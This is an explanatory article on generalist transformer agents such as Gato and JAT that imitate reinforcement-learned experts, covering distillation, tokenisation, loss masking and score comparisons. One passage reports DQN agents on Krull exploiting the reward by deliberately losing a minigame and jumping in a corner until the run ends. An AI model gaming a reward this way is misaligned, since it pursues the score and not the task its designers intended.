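# Generalist transformer agents trained to imitate reinforcement-learned experts

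## What are these agents, and what do they learn from?

A generalist agent is a single neural network that acts in many different environments with one set of weights. The best-known example is Gato, from the AI laboratory DeepMind, which plays Atari video games, captions photographs and stacks blocks with a robot arm. Reed, Żołna and colleagues trained it on 604 tasks without having it practise any of them (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). Specialised agents had already learned the simulated tasks by trial and error, and Gato learned to reproduce recordings of what they did. Its training data also included some text and captioned images.

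So there are two rounds of learning behind such an agent, the specialists' and its own, and they work quite differently.

### Learning from reward

The specialists learn by reinforcement learning, which means that they act, collect a numerical reward, and adjust to collect more of it. For example, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, from the screen image alone. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, here the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It picks an *action*, one of the joystick moves, and receives a *reward*, the change in score, which is +1 when it wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 on most steps. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one game, start to finish). Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the return lies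 between −21 and 21. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action, and reinforcement learning is a search for a policy with a high return. In these experiments, a policy that pressed buttons at random averaged −20.4, a human with about two hours' practice scored −3, and the trained network averaged 20.

The hard part is working out which action earned the reward, since a point may arrive long after the stroke that won it. The method of Mnih and colleagues, the deep Q-network or DQN, has the network output a number $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in the current situation $s$. That number estimates the future reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number and now and then a random one, to explore. Training then pushes $Q(s,a)$ towards

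$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward $r$ just received plus the network's own estimate of the best it can do from the next situation $s'$, with a factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

The network's own estimates supply part of its training target, so the target shifts as the weights change. The data shift too, because if moving left currently looks best, the agent will mostly collect experience from the left-hand side. Mnih and colleagues damped these feedback loops by storing the last million frames and training on random samples of them. This worked on the games they tried, though it was not guaranteed to.

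### Learning from recordings

Supervised learning avoids both problems. Someone supplies examples with the right answers attached, such as labeled photographs, and those answers stay fixed throughout training. The network predicts an answer for each example, a loss function measures the error, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning with behaviour as the data. An *expert* plays, and a recorder stores its *trajectories*, the sequences of observations and actions (sometimes with rewards) from each episode. The expert can be a human with a joystick, a hand-written controller or an already trained policy, as Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, points out. For the agents at issue here it is nearly always a reinforcement-learned policy, and "expert" then means only that its behaviour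 serves as the training data. It need not be the best player known, or even a good one. The network that learns from the recordings is the *student*. For an expert action $a$ in situation $s$, the student's loss is

$$-\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, gives to that action. Suppose the Pong expert moved its paddle up. A student that gave "up" a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 incurs 0.11. Averaging over all the recorded steps and nudging $\theta$ downhill is the entire method.

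That formula contains no reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines behaviour cloning as learning a mapping from states to actions without modelling the reward function. A student cloned from Pong recordings doesn't need the score, and if the expert had been playing to lose, the same training would produce a student that loses.

### Why actions can be tokens

The students from 2021 onwards are mostly transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on a sequence of *tokens*, items from a fixed vocabulary; in text, a token is a word or a piece of one. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position $i$ produces a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$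 and a value $v_i$, and its output is a weighted average of the values,

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}.$$

Positions whose keys match the query get more weight, so the network can use a relevant item however far back it is in the sequence. The condition $j \le i$ is the *causal mask*, which stops each position from using later tokens. The network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next.

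The tokens need not be words. An Atari joystick has at most 18 distinct moves, so each move can be a token. A robot's joint torque is continuous, but one can divide its range into intervals (Gato uses 1,024) and use the interval's number as the token. The model takes images as small patches. A recorded game then becomes a long sequence of alternating screens and moves, and training the model to predict the move tokens is behaviour cloning, with the same loss as before. To play, one feeds the model the current screen, sends the predicted move to the game, appends the new screen and repeats.

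### From ten Atari games to one sequence model

Researchers copied several experts into one network before they used transformers to do it. Mnih and colleagues had used the same architecture and settings for every game but trained a separate network for each. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for one game could not play another well. In 2015, two groups tried to overcome this limit within weeks of each other using *policy distillation*, which trains one network to reproduce the behaviour of one or more already trained policies.

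In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind (2015) trained a separate DQN expert for each game, froze it, and had it play while they recorded the screens and its $Q$-values for all the actions. The student therefore learns how the expert ranked all the moves, not just which move came top, as in behaviour cloning. The results depended heavily on the loss. A student trained to match the raw $Q$-values reached only 34% of its expert's score on Breakout. At fifteen decisions a second, one move rarely changes the outcome much, so the values of good and bad moves are close together, and a small error in copying them can reverse their order. Rusu and colleagues therefore converted the values into sharply peaked probabilities, proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$ with $\tau = 0.01$, which turns a gap of 0.05 between two values into a ratio of about 150 to 1. With that loss,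 the Breakout student reached 95%.

They went on to distil ten games into one student, four times the size of a single expert, with a separate output layer for each game and a label to select the right one. It scored 89.3% of its experts' level, taking the geometric mean over the games. (This is a plain ratio of scores, not a scale on which random play counts as zero.)

In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained a network no larger than one expert to play eight games. This student network played the games itself while learning, and the experts supplied the training targets for the situations it reached. The researchers describe its performance as close to the experts' on seven of the eight games, which is generous. By their own figures, its average score was 59% of the expert's on Crazy Climber, 68% on Space Invaders and 28% on Seaquest. On Atlantis it was 288%, but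 much of that lead comes from the expert's erratic play, since the student's best score was only 8% higher than the expert's.

Distillation spread quickly after that. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) describes it as an important tool in deep reinforcement learning, but notes that many formulations were in use and that subtle differences between them could drastically change the results.

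In June 2021, two groups proposed using transformers to treat control as sequence prediction. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) represents a trajectory as a repeating series of three items (the return still to come, the state and the action) and trains a network to predict the actions. At test time, the user specifies the desired return and the network produces actions to match. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduces the Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states and rewards as well as actions. It gives each dimension of a state or action its own token, and it plans by generating many possible continuations and keeping those with the most predicted reward. Janner and colleagues note that if prediction stops after the next action, their method reduces exactly to the simplest form of behaviour cloning.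 Both papers gave evidence that a plain sequence model could compete with algorithms designed for learning from a fixed set of recordings, though neither group was trying to build a generalist. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still has a chapter on the approach.

Gato combined the two lines of work by learning from many experts, as in 2015, and treating the data as one undifferentiated stream of tokens, as in 2021. Parisotto and Gómez Colmenarejo worked on both the earlier research and Gato.

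### Why copy experts at all?

Training one network directly on the rewards of several games, instead of having it imitate experts, worked poorly in 2015 experiments. Rusu and colleagues trained a single DQN on three games and got 83.5% of what separate DQNs achieved, while a distilled student of the same design got 116.9%. In preliminary runs with ten games, the jointly trained DQN did no better than chance on most of them. Parisotto and colleagues found that their joint networks concentrated on a few games, such as Boxing and Enduro, and made little or no progress on others, such as Breakout and Pong. Rusu and colleagues attributed the failure to interference between the policies, reward scales that differ between games, and the instability of learning $Q$-values. Training each expert on a single game avoids the first two problems, and distilling probabilities instead of $Q$-values prevents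 them from recurring in the student.

The comparison used DQNs from 2015, though, so it shouldn't be generalized beyond them. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source agent similar to Gato. It cites later work in which one network learns many tasks by reinforcement learning and learning some tasks helps with others, although there is still a risk that they interfere.

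The more lasting reason is that supervised training is stable. Parisotto and colleagues contrast the $Q$-learning target, which "recursively relies on itself", with the fixed output of a finished expert. Rusu and colleagues got a similar effect while the expert, a DQN, was still learning. They trained a student to copy the best version of the DQN so far, and the student's scores stayed far steadier than the DQN's.

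Reinforcement-learning runs produce large logs as a by-product, and these recordings can be reused as training data. Chen and colleagues trained their Atari models on 500,000 of the 50 million steps taken by an earlier DQN agent, without collecting any new gameplay for training. For Gato, Reed and colleagues recorded part of what the specialist agents experienced during training, and found it effective to keep only the episodes with at least 80% of the expert's return.

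Someone has to train the experts first, and for a task that no agent can yet do, there is nothing to copy. Gallouédec and colleagues name this dependence on existing policies as a limitation of distillation. The student can also need a lot of data. In *Policy Distillation*, a single-game student learned from 500 hours of play, less than half of what its expert had needed, but the ten-game student took 34,000 hours.

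Whether the trade is a good one depends on how close a student comes to its experts and whether its training helps with tasks that no expert showed it. An average is a poor guide to the first, because it can hide large differences between games. The ten-game student averaged 89.3% of its experts' performance, but reached 32% on Space Invaders and 155% on Seaquest. Early evidence on new tasks was mixed. When Parisotto and colleagues used their student as the starting point for learning seven new Atari games, it clearly sped up learning on three of them and seemed to slow it on Robotank, the only first-person 3D game in the set.

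Scores alone cannot show whether these agents pursue goals. On the game Krull, every DQN that Parisotto and colleagues trained learned the same odd routine. It deliberately lost the opening minigame, went to a spiderweb minigame that gives many points for jumping, and jumped in a corner there until the spider ended the run. The DQNs learned this routine because it earned reward. A student cloned from recordings of it would presumably do the same, even though it was never trained on reward, and nobody could tell the two apart by watching them play Krull. An agent pursues a goal when it chooses actions for their outcomes. To test whether the student does this, one could stop awarding points for jumping in the corner and see whether it finds another way to score or keeps jumping.

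## How did Gato turn hundreds of trained agents into one network?

Reed and colleagues gathered recordings of many experts, discarded the weak episodes, converted the rest into tokens and trained one transformer, Gato, to predict some of those tokens. Gato learned about each environment only from these recordings, so the choice of recordings limited what it could learn.

### Who made the recordings

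Of Gato's 604 tasks, 596 are control tasks, in which an agent acts in an environment, and the other eight are text and image datasets. The number of experts per control task varied widely. A single agent made the recordings for all 254 tasks from DM Lab, a set of first-person 3D levels. The researchers trained it on 18 levels that generate a new map for each episode, then recorded it playing those and 237 handcrafted levels. They kept one of the 255 levels out of Gato's training as a test. Modular RL has only 38 tasks, which are simulated walkers, hoppers and humanoids with some of their limbs removed, but the researchers trained agents from 30 random seeds on each body, for a total of 1,140 training runs.

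| Domain | Source of the recordings | Tasks | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM Lab (3D levels) | one IMPALA agent | 254 | 9.4% |
| Atari, two sets | Muesli agents | 79 | 19.5% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | Muesli agent | 1 | 1.3% |
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | scripted bot | 46 | 9.1% |
| DM Control Suite (simulated bodies), from physical state | D4PG agents | 82 | 10.7% |
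| DM Control Suite, from images | MPO-based agents | 28 | 7.1% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | MPO | 45 | 9.0% |
| Procgen (generated arcade games) | R2D2 agents | 16 | 5.3% |
| Modular RL | D4PG agents | 38 | 8.2% |
| DM Manipulation Playground (simulated arm) | CRR agent | 4 | 1.7% |
| RGB Stacking (blocks), simulated and real | an earlier stacking agent | 2 | 2.7% |
| Playroom | no entry in the appendix on data | 1 | 1.3% |
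| Text and images | web text, captions, questions about images | 8 | 14.7% |

The capitalised names in the second column are reinforcement-learning algorithms. The researchers used Muesli, IMPALA and R2D2 for tasks where the agent picks from a short list of moves, and D4PG and MPO where it sets continuous quantities such as joint torques. CRR learns from a fixed set of recordings, in this case human demonstrations, so on those four tasks Gato imitated an agent that had learned from humans. The BabyAI bot was programmed rather than trained. It uses extra information about each level to work out an optimal solution, and the researchers recorded 100,000 episodes of it on every level.

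An expert and the student that imitates it can have different inputs. The BabyAI bot has access to information about the level that a student cannot observe, so a student may be unable to copy choices that depended on it. On the Manipulation Playground, the student had more information than the expert, because Gato trained on the simulator's record of where everything was, while the CRR agent worked from images.

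### Which episodes they kept

A Muesli agent practised each Atari game for 200 million steps, and Reed and colleagues saved about 20,000 of its episodes at random. A log like that includes the agent's early fumbling, which is why they kept only the episodes with at least 80% of the *expert return*. They define it as the best performance that the expert kept up over a stretch of episodes:

$$R_{\text{expert}} = \max_{j}\; \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=j}^{j+W-1} R_i .$$

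Here $R_i$ is the return of the $i$-th recorded episode and $W$ is the number of episodes in the window. Suppose an expert's ten recorded episodes had returns of 1, 3, 2, 8, 12, 19, 21, 20, 15 and 17, in that order, and the window is three episodes. The highest average over three consecutive episodes comes from 19, 21 and 20, so the expert return is 20 and the threshold is 80% of that, or 16. The filter keeps the four episodes with returns of 19, 21, 20 and 17. It discards the one with a return of 15, even though the agent was nearly done training by then. Averaging over a window prevents one lucky episode from determining the threshold.

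The published definition contradicts itself on the length of the window. In the text, Reed and colleagues set it at 10% of the episodes "or a minimum of 1000 episodes", which makes 1,000 the shortest window allowed. The formula beside it, $W = \min(1000,\, 0.1 \times N)$ for $N$ episodes, makes 1,000 the longest. With 20,000 episodes of an Atari game, the text gives a window of 2,000 and the formula one of 1,000. The shorter window can only raise the expert return or leave it the same, so under the formula the filter is at least as strict. (The printed sum also runs over $L$ episodes where the definition needs $W$, surely a slip, since $L$ is their symbol for the length of a token sequence.)

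The filter probably removed most of the Atari data. Twenty thousand episodes for each of 51 games would total about a million, but the final dataset has 63,400, or roughly 1,240 per game. Reed and colleagues don't break down the reduction by cause. For the block-stacking robot, they used a simpler rule, keeping only episodes that ended with the blocks correctly stacked. This left 387,000 simulated episodes and about 15,000 real ones.

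The remaining episodes can still come from several versions of the same expert, because the expert kept learning after it first met the threshold for inclusion. Suppose an earlier version always dodged left, a later one always dodged right, and both appear equally often in the dataset. The student then minimizes its loss by giving each move a probability of one half, unless something earlier in the sequence shows which version is playing.

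### The mix of data

After filtering, the control data came to 63 million episodes and, by the researchers' total, about 1.5 trillion tokens. More than two thirds of the tokens came from two variants of the DM Control Suite that randomly alter properties of the simulated body, such as its size, density and joint stiffness, while the Atari recordings made up about 0.1%.

Sampling tokens evenly would have included very little Atari data, so the researchers set the proportions by hand. Each training batch mixed the domains roughly equally, with extra weight for some larger and better datasets. Control data made up 85.3% of the training samples, and text and images made up the remaining 14.7%.

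Gato trained on some recordings many times and on others not at all. Training ran for a million batches of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, for a total of about 524 billion tokens, or a third of the size of the control data. Atari made up 19.5% of that total, or some 100 billion tokens drawn from a pool of 1.8 billion, so the average Atari token appeared more than fifty times. Gato trained on only about 2% of the largest randomised dataset, which held 791 billion tokens.

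### Turning everything into tokens

Gato encodes text with a method taken from language models. A standard tool, SentencePiece, splits the text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 and gives each piece a number from 0 to 31,999. Values that are already whole numbers, such as Atari button presses, stay as numbers from 0 to 1,023. The published ranges overlap, so 7 can stand for a piece of a word in one sequence and a joystick move in another, and the network has to distinguish them using the surrounding tokens.

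Continuous quantities need rounding. Take a joint torque of 0.3, on a scale where −1 is full force in one direction and 1 is full force in the other. The torque lies 65% of the way along, since $(0.3+1)/2 = 0.65$, and $0.65 \times 1024 = 665.6$, so it falls in interval 665 of Gato's 1,024. Adding 32,000 keeps the number clear of the text vocabulary and gives token 32,665. To turn the token back into a torque, one subtracts 32,000 and takes the middle of interval 665:

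$$\frac{665.5}{1024}\times 2 - 1 \approx 0.2998 .$$

The round trip costs 0.0002 of full force. It can never cost more than about 0.001, half the width of an interval.

Sensor readings have no such tidy range. A joint might turn at 0.01 radians a second or at 50, and 1,024 equal intervals covering both would lump all the slow speeds together. Reed and colleagues first squeeze such readings with a *mu-law*, a formula that Google DeepMind's WaveNet had used for audio:

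$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(100\,|x| + 1)}{\ln(256 \times 100 + 1)} .$$

The logarithm gives small values a large part of the scale. A joint speed of 3 becomes $F(3) = 0.562$, which falls in interval 799 and becomes token 32,799; reversing the steps gives 2.98. Near zero the intervals are about 0.0002 wide, and for large readings each spans about 2% of the reading. Readings beyond ±256 are clipped to that limit. Gato doesn't apply the mu-law to torques and other actions, because they already lie between −1 and 1 in all of its environments.

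The researchers cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, ordered left to right and top to bottom. A small image-processing network turns each square, or *patch*, into a list of 2,048 numbers without first giving it a token number. For every other token, the transformer looks up a list of the same length in a table. The researchers then add position information to both kinds of list, recording where the item stood within its timestep and, for a patch, where it lay in the image. All action tokens share one position code.

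A *timestep* is one round of observing and acting. Its text comes first, followed by its image patches and then its sensor readings, a separator token and the action. With $k$ text tokens, $m$ patches, $n$ readings and $A$ action tokens, an episode of $T$ timesteps has a length of

$$L = T\,(k + m + n + 1 + A).$$

That sum doesn't include rewards. Reed and colleagues recorded the rewards and used them to filter episodes, but Gato doesn't receive them as input. This distinguishes it from the Decision Transformer and from the agent of Gallouédec and colleagues, which receives the latest reward along with each observation.

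### What the loss rewards

For one sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives to token $x_i$ after the ones before it. The loss for a batch is the sum over its sequences. The *mask* $m_i$ is 1 if token $x_i$ is text or part of an action the expert took, and 0 otherwise. Wherever the mask is 0, the network's prediction has no effect on the loss. Gato therefore never learns to predict the next screen, the next sensor reading or the next reward. The observations are there only to help it predict actions and text.

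This is the ordinary training loss of a language model with a mask added, which makes the control part the behaviour-cloning loss. When an action takes several tokens, as it does for an arm with several joints, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so minimising the loss still raises the probability of the expert's action. The torque for the second joint can depend on the one already chosen for the first, so the network can learn that the expert moves both joints left or both right, rather than one each way.

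The mask leaves few predictions to train on in some sequences. An Atari timestep takes about 22 tokens, only one of which is an action, so a full sequence of 1,024 tokens has about 46 predictions that count toward the loss. In a sequence of plain text, nearly all 1,024 count. An average batch of 512 sequences has about 100 from Atari and 34 of plain text, giving about 4,600 Atari predictions and 35,000 text predictions. The formula as printed weights every prediction equally, so plain text contributed more than seven times as many terms to the loss as Atari did, with about a third as many sequences.

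Reed and colleagues named predicting images and other observations as a possible next step, and later work tried it. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot-arm agent from Google DeepMind that keeps Gato's method for actions and sensor readings. A separate, already trained network converts each image into 64 tokens from a fixed codebook, which gives the transformer specific tokens to predict. Performance improved when the loss also covered the image tokens five timesteps ahead; one step ahead, the image has often barely changed. Gallouédec and colleagues likewise found that predicting observations helped their agent learn. Neither result comes from Gato itself, and Bousmalis and colleagues link theirs to the image codebook, which Gato lacks. Still, the two groups used different image encoders, and both benefited from predicting observations, which Gato's mask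 excludes from the loss.

### How Gato knows which task it is on

Unlike the ten-game student from 2015, Gato has no task labels or separate output layers. This hardly matters on Atari, where Pong looks nothing like Breakout, but tasks that share a body, an observation format and a set of actions are harder to tell apart. In Meta-World, for instance, the same simulated arm opens a faucet in one task and closes it in another, and it is hard to tell from the arm's initial position which of the two is wanted.

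To help the network tell which task it should perform, Reed and colleagues borrow a method from language models, which can infer a task from examples placed before the text. In training, a quarter of the sequences in each batch begin with a *prompt*, a piece of another episode by the same expert on the same task. Half of these prompts come from the end of that episode, which in many domains shows a successful outcome, such as stacked blocks. The other half come from a random point in the episode. The remaining sequences have no prompt, so the network has to identify the task from the observations and actions in the sequence itself.

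A prompt from the same expert can show both the task and how that expert performs it, which helps to predict the expert's next action where two experts differ.

By default, Gato's prompt at test time is the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration, which may cover all of a short episode but leaves out the end of a long one. In training, half the prompts came from the end of an episode, and these worked most like a statement of the goal, but the default test setup rarely uses them.

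RoboCat specifies the task more explicitly, by including a picture of the finished task in every timestep of its input. Bousmalis and colleagues obtain these pictures without extra work by using the last frame of each episode as its goal. An episode that failed at its assigned task can still serve as training data, because it succeeded in reaching its own last frame. For Gato, the researchers kept only good episodes.

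### Acting, one token at a time

To run Gato, Reed and colleagues give it the tokens of the prompt, followed by those of the first observation. Gato outputs probabilities for the first action token, and the program samples a token from them and appends it to the input. This repeats until the action is complete, which takes one token for an Atari move and several for a robot arm. The program then converts the tokens into a button press or a set of torques and adds the next observation to the input. From then on, Gato's own actions appear in the input where the expert's appeared in training, which can cause it to make mistakes.

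The network can take in 1,024 tokens at once. For Atari, the formula for sequence length shows how much play that is. There is no text and there are no sensor readings, so $k = n = 0$, and a move is one token. An image of 80 by 64 pixels, the size in the paper's worked example of patches, makes $5 \times 4 = 20$ patches. Each timestep then takes $20 + 1 + 1 = 22$ tokens, and

$$\frac{1024}{22} \approx 46.5 ,$$

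so 46 complete timesteps fit. At the fifteen decisions a second of the early DQN work, that is about three seconds of play.

Gallouédec and colleagues put their own agent's window on Atari at 19 times Gato's, which is hard to reconcile with this count of 22 tokens per timestep. Their agent uses two embeddings per timestep, one for the observation and one for the action, and attends over at most 512 embeddings, or 256 timesteps. That is five or six times Gato's window at 22 tokens per timestep. A ratio of 19 would leave Gato only 13 or 14 timesteps of about 75 tokens each, which the size of its dataset makes unlikely. Gato's Atari episodes average about 19,900 tokens, which at 22 per timestep is around 900 decisions, or a minute of play. At 75 per timestep, they would last less than twenty seconds, which is very short for episodes that passed a test of skill.

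Robot data fills the context window faster. The block-stacking robot has two cameras that each produce a 128 by 128 pixel image. Dividing the simulated dataset's token count by its number of episodes and the 400 timesteps in each gives about 158 tokens per timestep, so Gato's 1,024-token window holds six or seven timesteps, or about a third of a second of movement. RoboCat's window is the same size but must also fit goal images, and Bousmalis and colleagues put it at roughly three timesteps.

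A prompt takes up part of the same window. In Atari, a full prompt and 46 timesteps of play are twice what fits, so the demonstration soon drops out of the window. To reduce this problem, Reed and colleagues gave Gato a *Transformer-XL memory* at test time, which stores the network's internal results for earlier tokens so that later ones can still use them. They found that it helped, although Gato had trained without it. In training, no action could depend on anything more than 1,024 tokens back, so when an expert acted on something it had observed a minute earlier, Gato had to learn the action without seeing the reason for it. The short window also left little room for teaching Gato a new environment by demonstration.

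### Size, cost and the speed of a robot

Gato has 1.18 billion weights in 24 layers. Training took a million steps over about four days on a 16-by-16 slice of Google's TPU v3 chips. Gallouédec and colleagues' open-source agent, less than a sixth of Gato's size, took about nine days to train on eight graphics processors, so a small group can do this kind of training if it starts from existing experts.

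Neither figure includes the experts. The Muesli agents on the 51 standard Atari games alone took about ten billion steps of practice between them.

Gato has 1.18 billion weights, which was small compared with language models even in 2022. The researchers kept it small because it had to control a real robot. The stacking robot needs a new command 20 times a second, which leaves 0.05 seconds to read the cameras and joints, run the network and produce an action. A larger network takes longer to run, and real blocks keep moving while it computes, whereas an Atari simulator can pause until the action is ready.

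Even at this size, Reed and colleagues had to make two changes to speed up the network on the robot. Producing an action token by token would have meant running the network once for each component of the action (the arm's movement in three directions, a fourth velocity and the gripper). They instead trained the network with the action tokens blanked out in its input, so that it could output all the components in one run. As a result, no component can depend on the choice made for another, as it can where Gato produces tokens one at a time. They also shortened the context from 1,024 tokens to a length of 1, presumably a single timestep. With both changes, the network still exceeded its limit of 0.05 seconds by about 0.01 seconds on the graphics cards in their robots. Gato therefore seems to have stacked blocks on the real robot using only the current camera images and joint readings, with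 no demonstration or earlier timesteps in its context.

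## How closely did the students match their experts?

On average, Gato got about two thirds of the way from random play to its experts' level. That average gives equal weight to twelve groups of simulated tasks, whose own averages range from 26% to 93%. These percentages are *expert-normalised scores*, which place the student's average return on a scale that runs from a random policy to the expert that supplied the recordings:

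$$\text{score} = \frac{R_{\text{student}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}} .$$

Gallouédec and colleagues published their agent's raw returns. On Pong, a random policy averages −20.7, their expert 21.0 and their student 13.7. The student covers 34.4 of the 41.7 points between random play and the expert, so it scores 82%. The *human-normalised score* is calculated the same way, with a reference human player in place of the expert.

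The same percentage can mean very different play in different games. On Pong, 50% is a return of about zero, which means the agent wins about as many points as it loses. On Breakout, where the random policy averages 1.7 and the expert 703, 50% is a score of 352.

### Gato on its training tasks

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task it had trained on and averaged the scores. Gato's expert-normalized score was above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks.

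That denominator is too large, because it includes the eight text and image datasets, which have no expert to compare with, and the real stacking robot, which isn't a simulated task. Of the 595 that remain, 450 is 76%. The appendix gives averages for most of the domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Gato's average score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 46 | 93.2% |
| DM Lab | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World | 45 | 87.0% |
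| DM Manipulation Playground | 4 | 83.8% |
| Sokoban | 1 | 68.0% |
| DM Control Suite, from physical state | 30 | 63.6% |
| Modular RL | 38 | 62.9% |
| Procgen | 16 | 60.8% |
| Block stacking, simulated | 1 | 58.0% |
| Atari, 28 further games | 28 | 57.8% |
| Atari, 51 standard games | 51 | 30.9% |
| DM Control Suite, from images | 28 | 26.3% |

(The randomised versions of the DM Control Suite, 52 tasks in all, and the Playroom task don't appear there.)

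DM Lab raises the total considerably. It supplies 254 of the tasks, and their average is 91.4%, so nearly all of them probably reached the 50% threshold. That would leave about 200 successes among the other 341 tasks, or a little under 60%. The average over all the tasks in the table is 76%, or 62% without DM Lab.

The 100% mark was also unusual in DM Lab, because the expert that set it had never trained on the 237 handcrafted levels. An expert trained on each level would presumably have scored higher, which would have lowered Gato's percentage. Reed and colleagues say the levels test a diverse range of skills, but also that they use almost the same map and differ mainly in looks, such as wall colour and lighting. A student that can copy the expert on one level can probably copy it on many, so the set amounts to far fewer than 237 separate tests.

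On Atari, Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of the 51 standard games and more than doubled the human score on 11, yet it averaged only 30.9% of its experts' level. Both are possible because the experts were far better than people at many of these games. Reed and colleagues say that the agents that generated the data still outperform Gato.

On BabyAI, Gato scored above 80% on all but three levels. It scored 75% on the hardest, BossLevel, which combines the skills of the others. The two published agents that Reed and colleagues found for comparison scored 77% and 90% after training on that level alone with a million demonstrations. Gato trained on about 100,000 demonstrations of BossLevel while also learning its other tasks.

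On Meta-World, Gato passed 50% of the expert score on 44 of 45 tasks, 80% on 35, and 90% on only three. So 32 tasks fell between 80% and 90%, a narrow range for tasks as different as hammering a nail and opening a window. The scale may be part of the reason. In one place, Reed and colleagues describe 100% as the expert's maximum score, but Gato trained on every episode that reached 80% of the expert return. A student that copied those episodes perfectly would average somewhat less than the expert's best.

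Gato's scores on the DM Control Suite, with physical state as input, are much more spread out. It passed 80% on 18 of the 30 tasks and stayed below 50% on nine.

All of these figures describe one trained network. Reed and colleagues considered it too expensive to train several and measure how much the results vary, though they saw no statistically significant differences between models on the parts of the benchmarks they checked. Fifty episodes can also be too few for a game whose scores vary widely. Gallouédec and colleagues' agent averaged 66,980 points on Atlantis, with a standard deviation of about 158,000 between episodes, so an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 22,000, a third of the agent's average.

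### Stacking blocks on the real robot

In the *Skill Mastery* test, a robot arm must stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. The test uses five sets of oddly shaped blocks that also appeared in the training data. Reed and colleagues used an earlier version of Gato, which processed images differently, and added 219,000 recordings of strong stacking agents to its training data for the test.

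On average, Gato succeeded in 75.6% of block-stacking attempts, compared with 74.6% for a behaviour-cloned network that other researchers had trained only for stacking. The differences were larger on some sets of blocks. Gato succeeded in 58% of attempts on the first set, compared with the other agent's 75.6%, and in 95.1% on the fifth, compared with 78.3%.

This compares two students, and the results don't include the experts' success rate on the same robot. Learning hundreds of other tasks didn't make Gato worse at stacking than a student dedicated to that task, but the comparison doesn't show how much performance either student lost relative to the experts.

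### Smaller jobs and larger networks

Reed and colleagues also trained students on a single domain each, which gives some idea of how much performance Gato lost by training on all the domains together.

Reed and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights, a fifteenth of Gato's size, on all 50 Meta-World tasks. It learned from recordings of 50 experts, each trained on one task. Unlike Gato, this student wasn't given the physics simulator's internal state. It averaged a 96.6% success rate over 500 attempts at each task, and Reed and colleagues believed it was the first single agent to come close to 100% on the whole benchmark. Only four tasks fell below 90%: pushing an object past a wall (78.4%), two tasks that involve reaching for a point (79.6% and 80.2%) and pulling with a stick (88.2%).

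These are success rates, so 96.6% isn't directly comparable to Gato's 87.0%, which is a share of the expert's return. An arm that finishes the task slowly still succeeds but collects less reward.

For Atari, Reed and colleagues trained a network of Gato's full size on the 51 standard games. It beat the average human on 44 of them, compared with Gato's 23. The experts themselves were below the average human on the other seven, so 44 is as many as one could expect from a student that imitates them. This doesn't mean the student equalled its experts. On a game where the expert scores twenty times the human average, a student could beat the average human and still fall 90% short of the expert. Reed and colleagues give no expert-normalised average for this agent.

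"A Generalist Agent" takes the gap between 23 and 44 games as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. This is plausible because both networks had the same number of weights, and Gato had to divide them among hundreds of tasks. But only 9.5% of Gato's training samples came from these games, so it may have had too little training on them, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Reed and colleagues tested the effect of size more directly by training networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights on the full mixture of data and tracking their scores as training went on. They averaged the scores within each domain and then averaged the domains, so the single Sokoban task counted as much as all of DM Lab. For the same amount of training data, larger networks scored higher. Three sizes are too few to forecast how large a network would need to be to equal its experts.

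### JAT, the open reproduction

Reed and colleagues published Gato's normalised results without the raw returns, so nobody outside DeepMind could check these scores in detail. The closest public counterpart is JAT ("Jack of All Trades"), by Gallouédec and colleagues, who released the network, its training data and the experts.

JAT and Gato differ in size, context window and access to rewards. JAT also outputs joint torques as continuous numbers, while Gato chooses among intervals, and JAT has no demonstration to follow at test time. JAT's experts on Atari, Meta-World and the MuJoCo tasks (simulated bodies that walk, swim or balance) learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each Atari expert trained for two billion steps, ten times as many as Gato's. For BabyAI, JAT learned from the same scripted bot as Gato.

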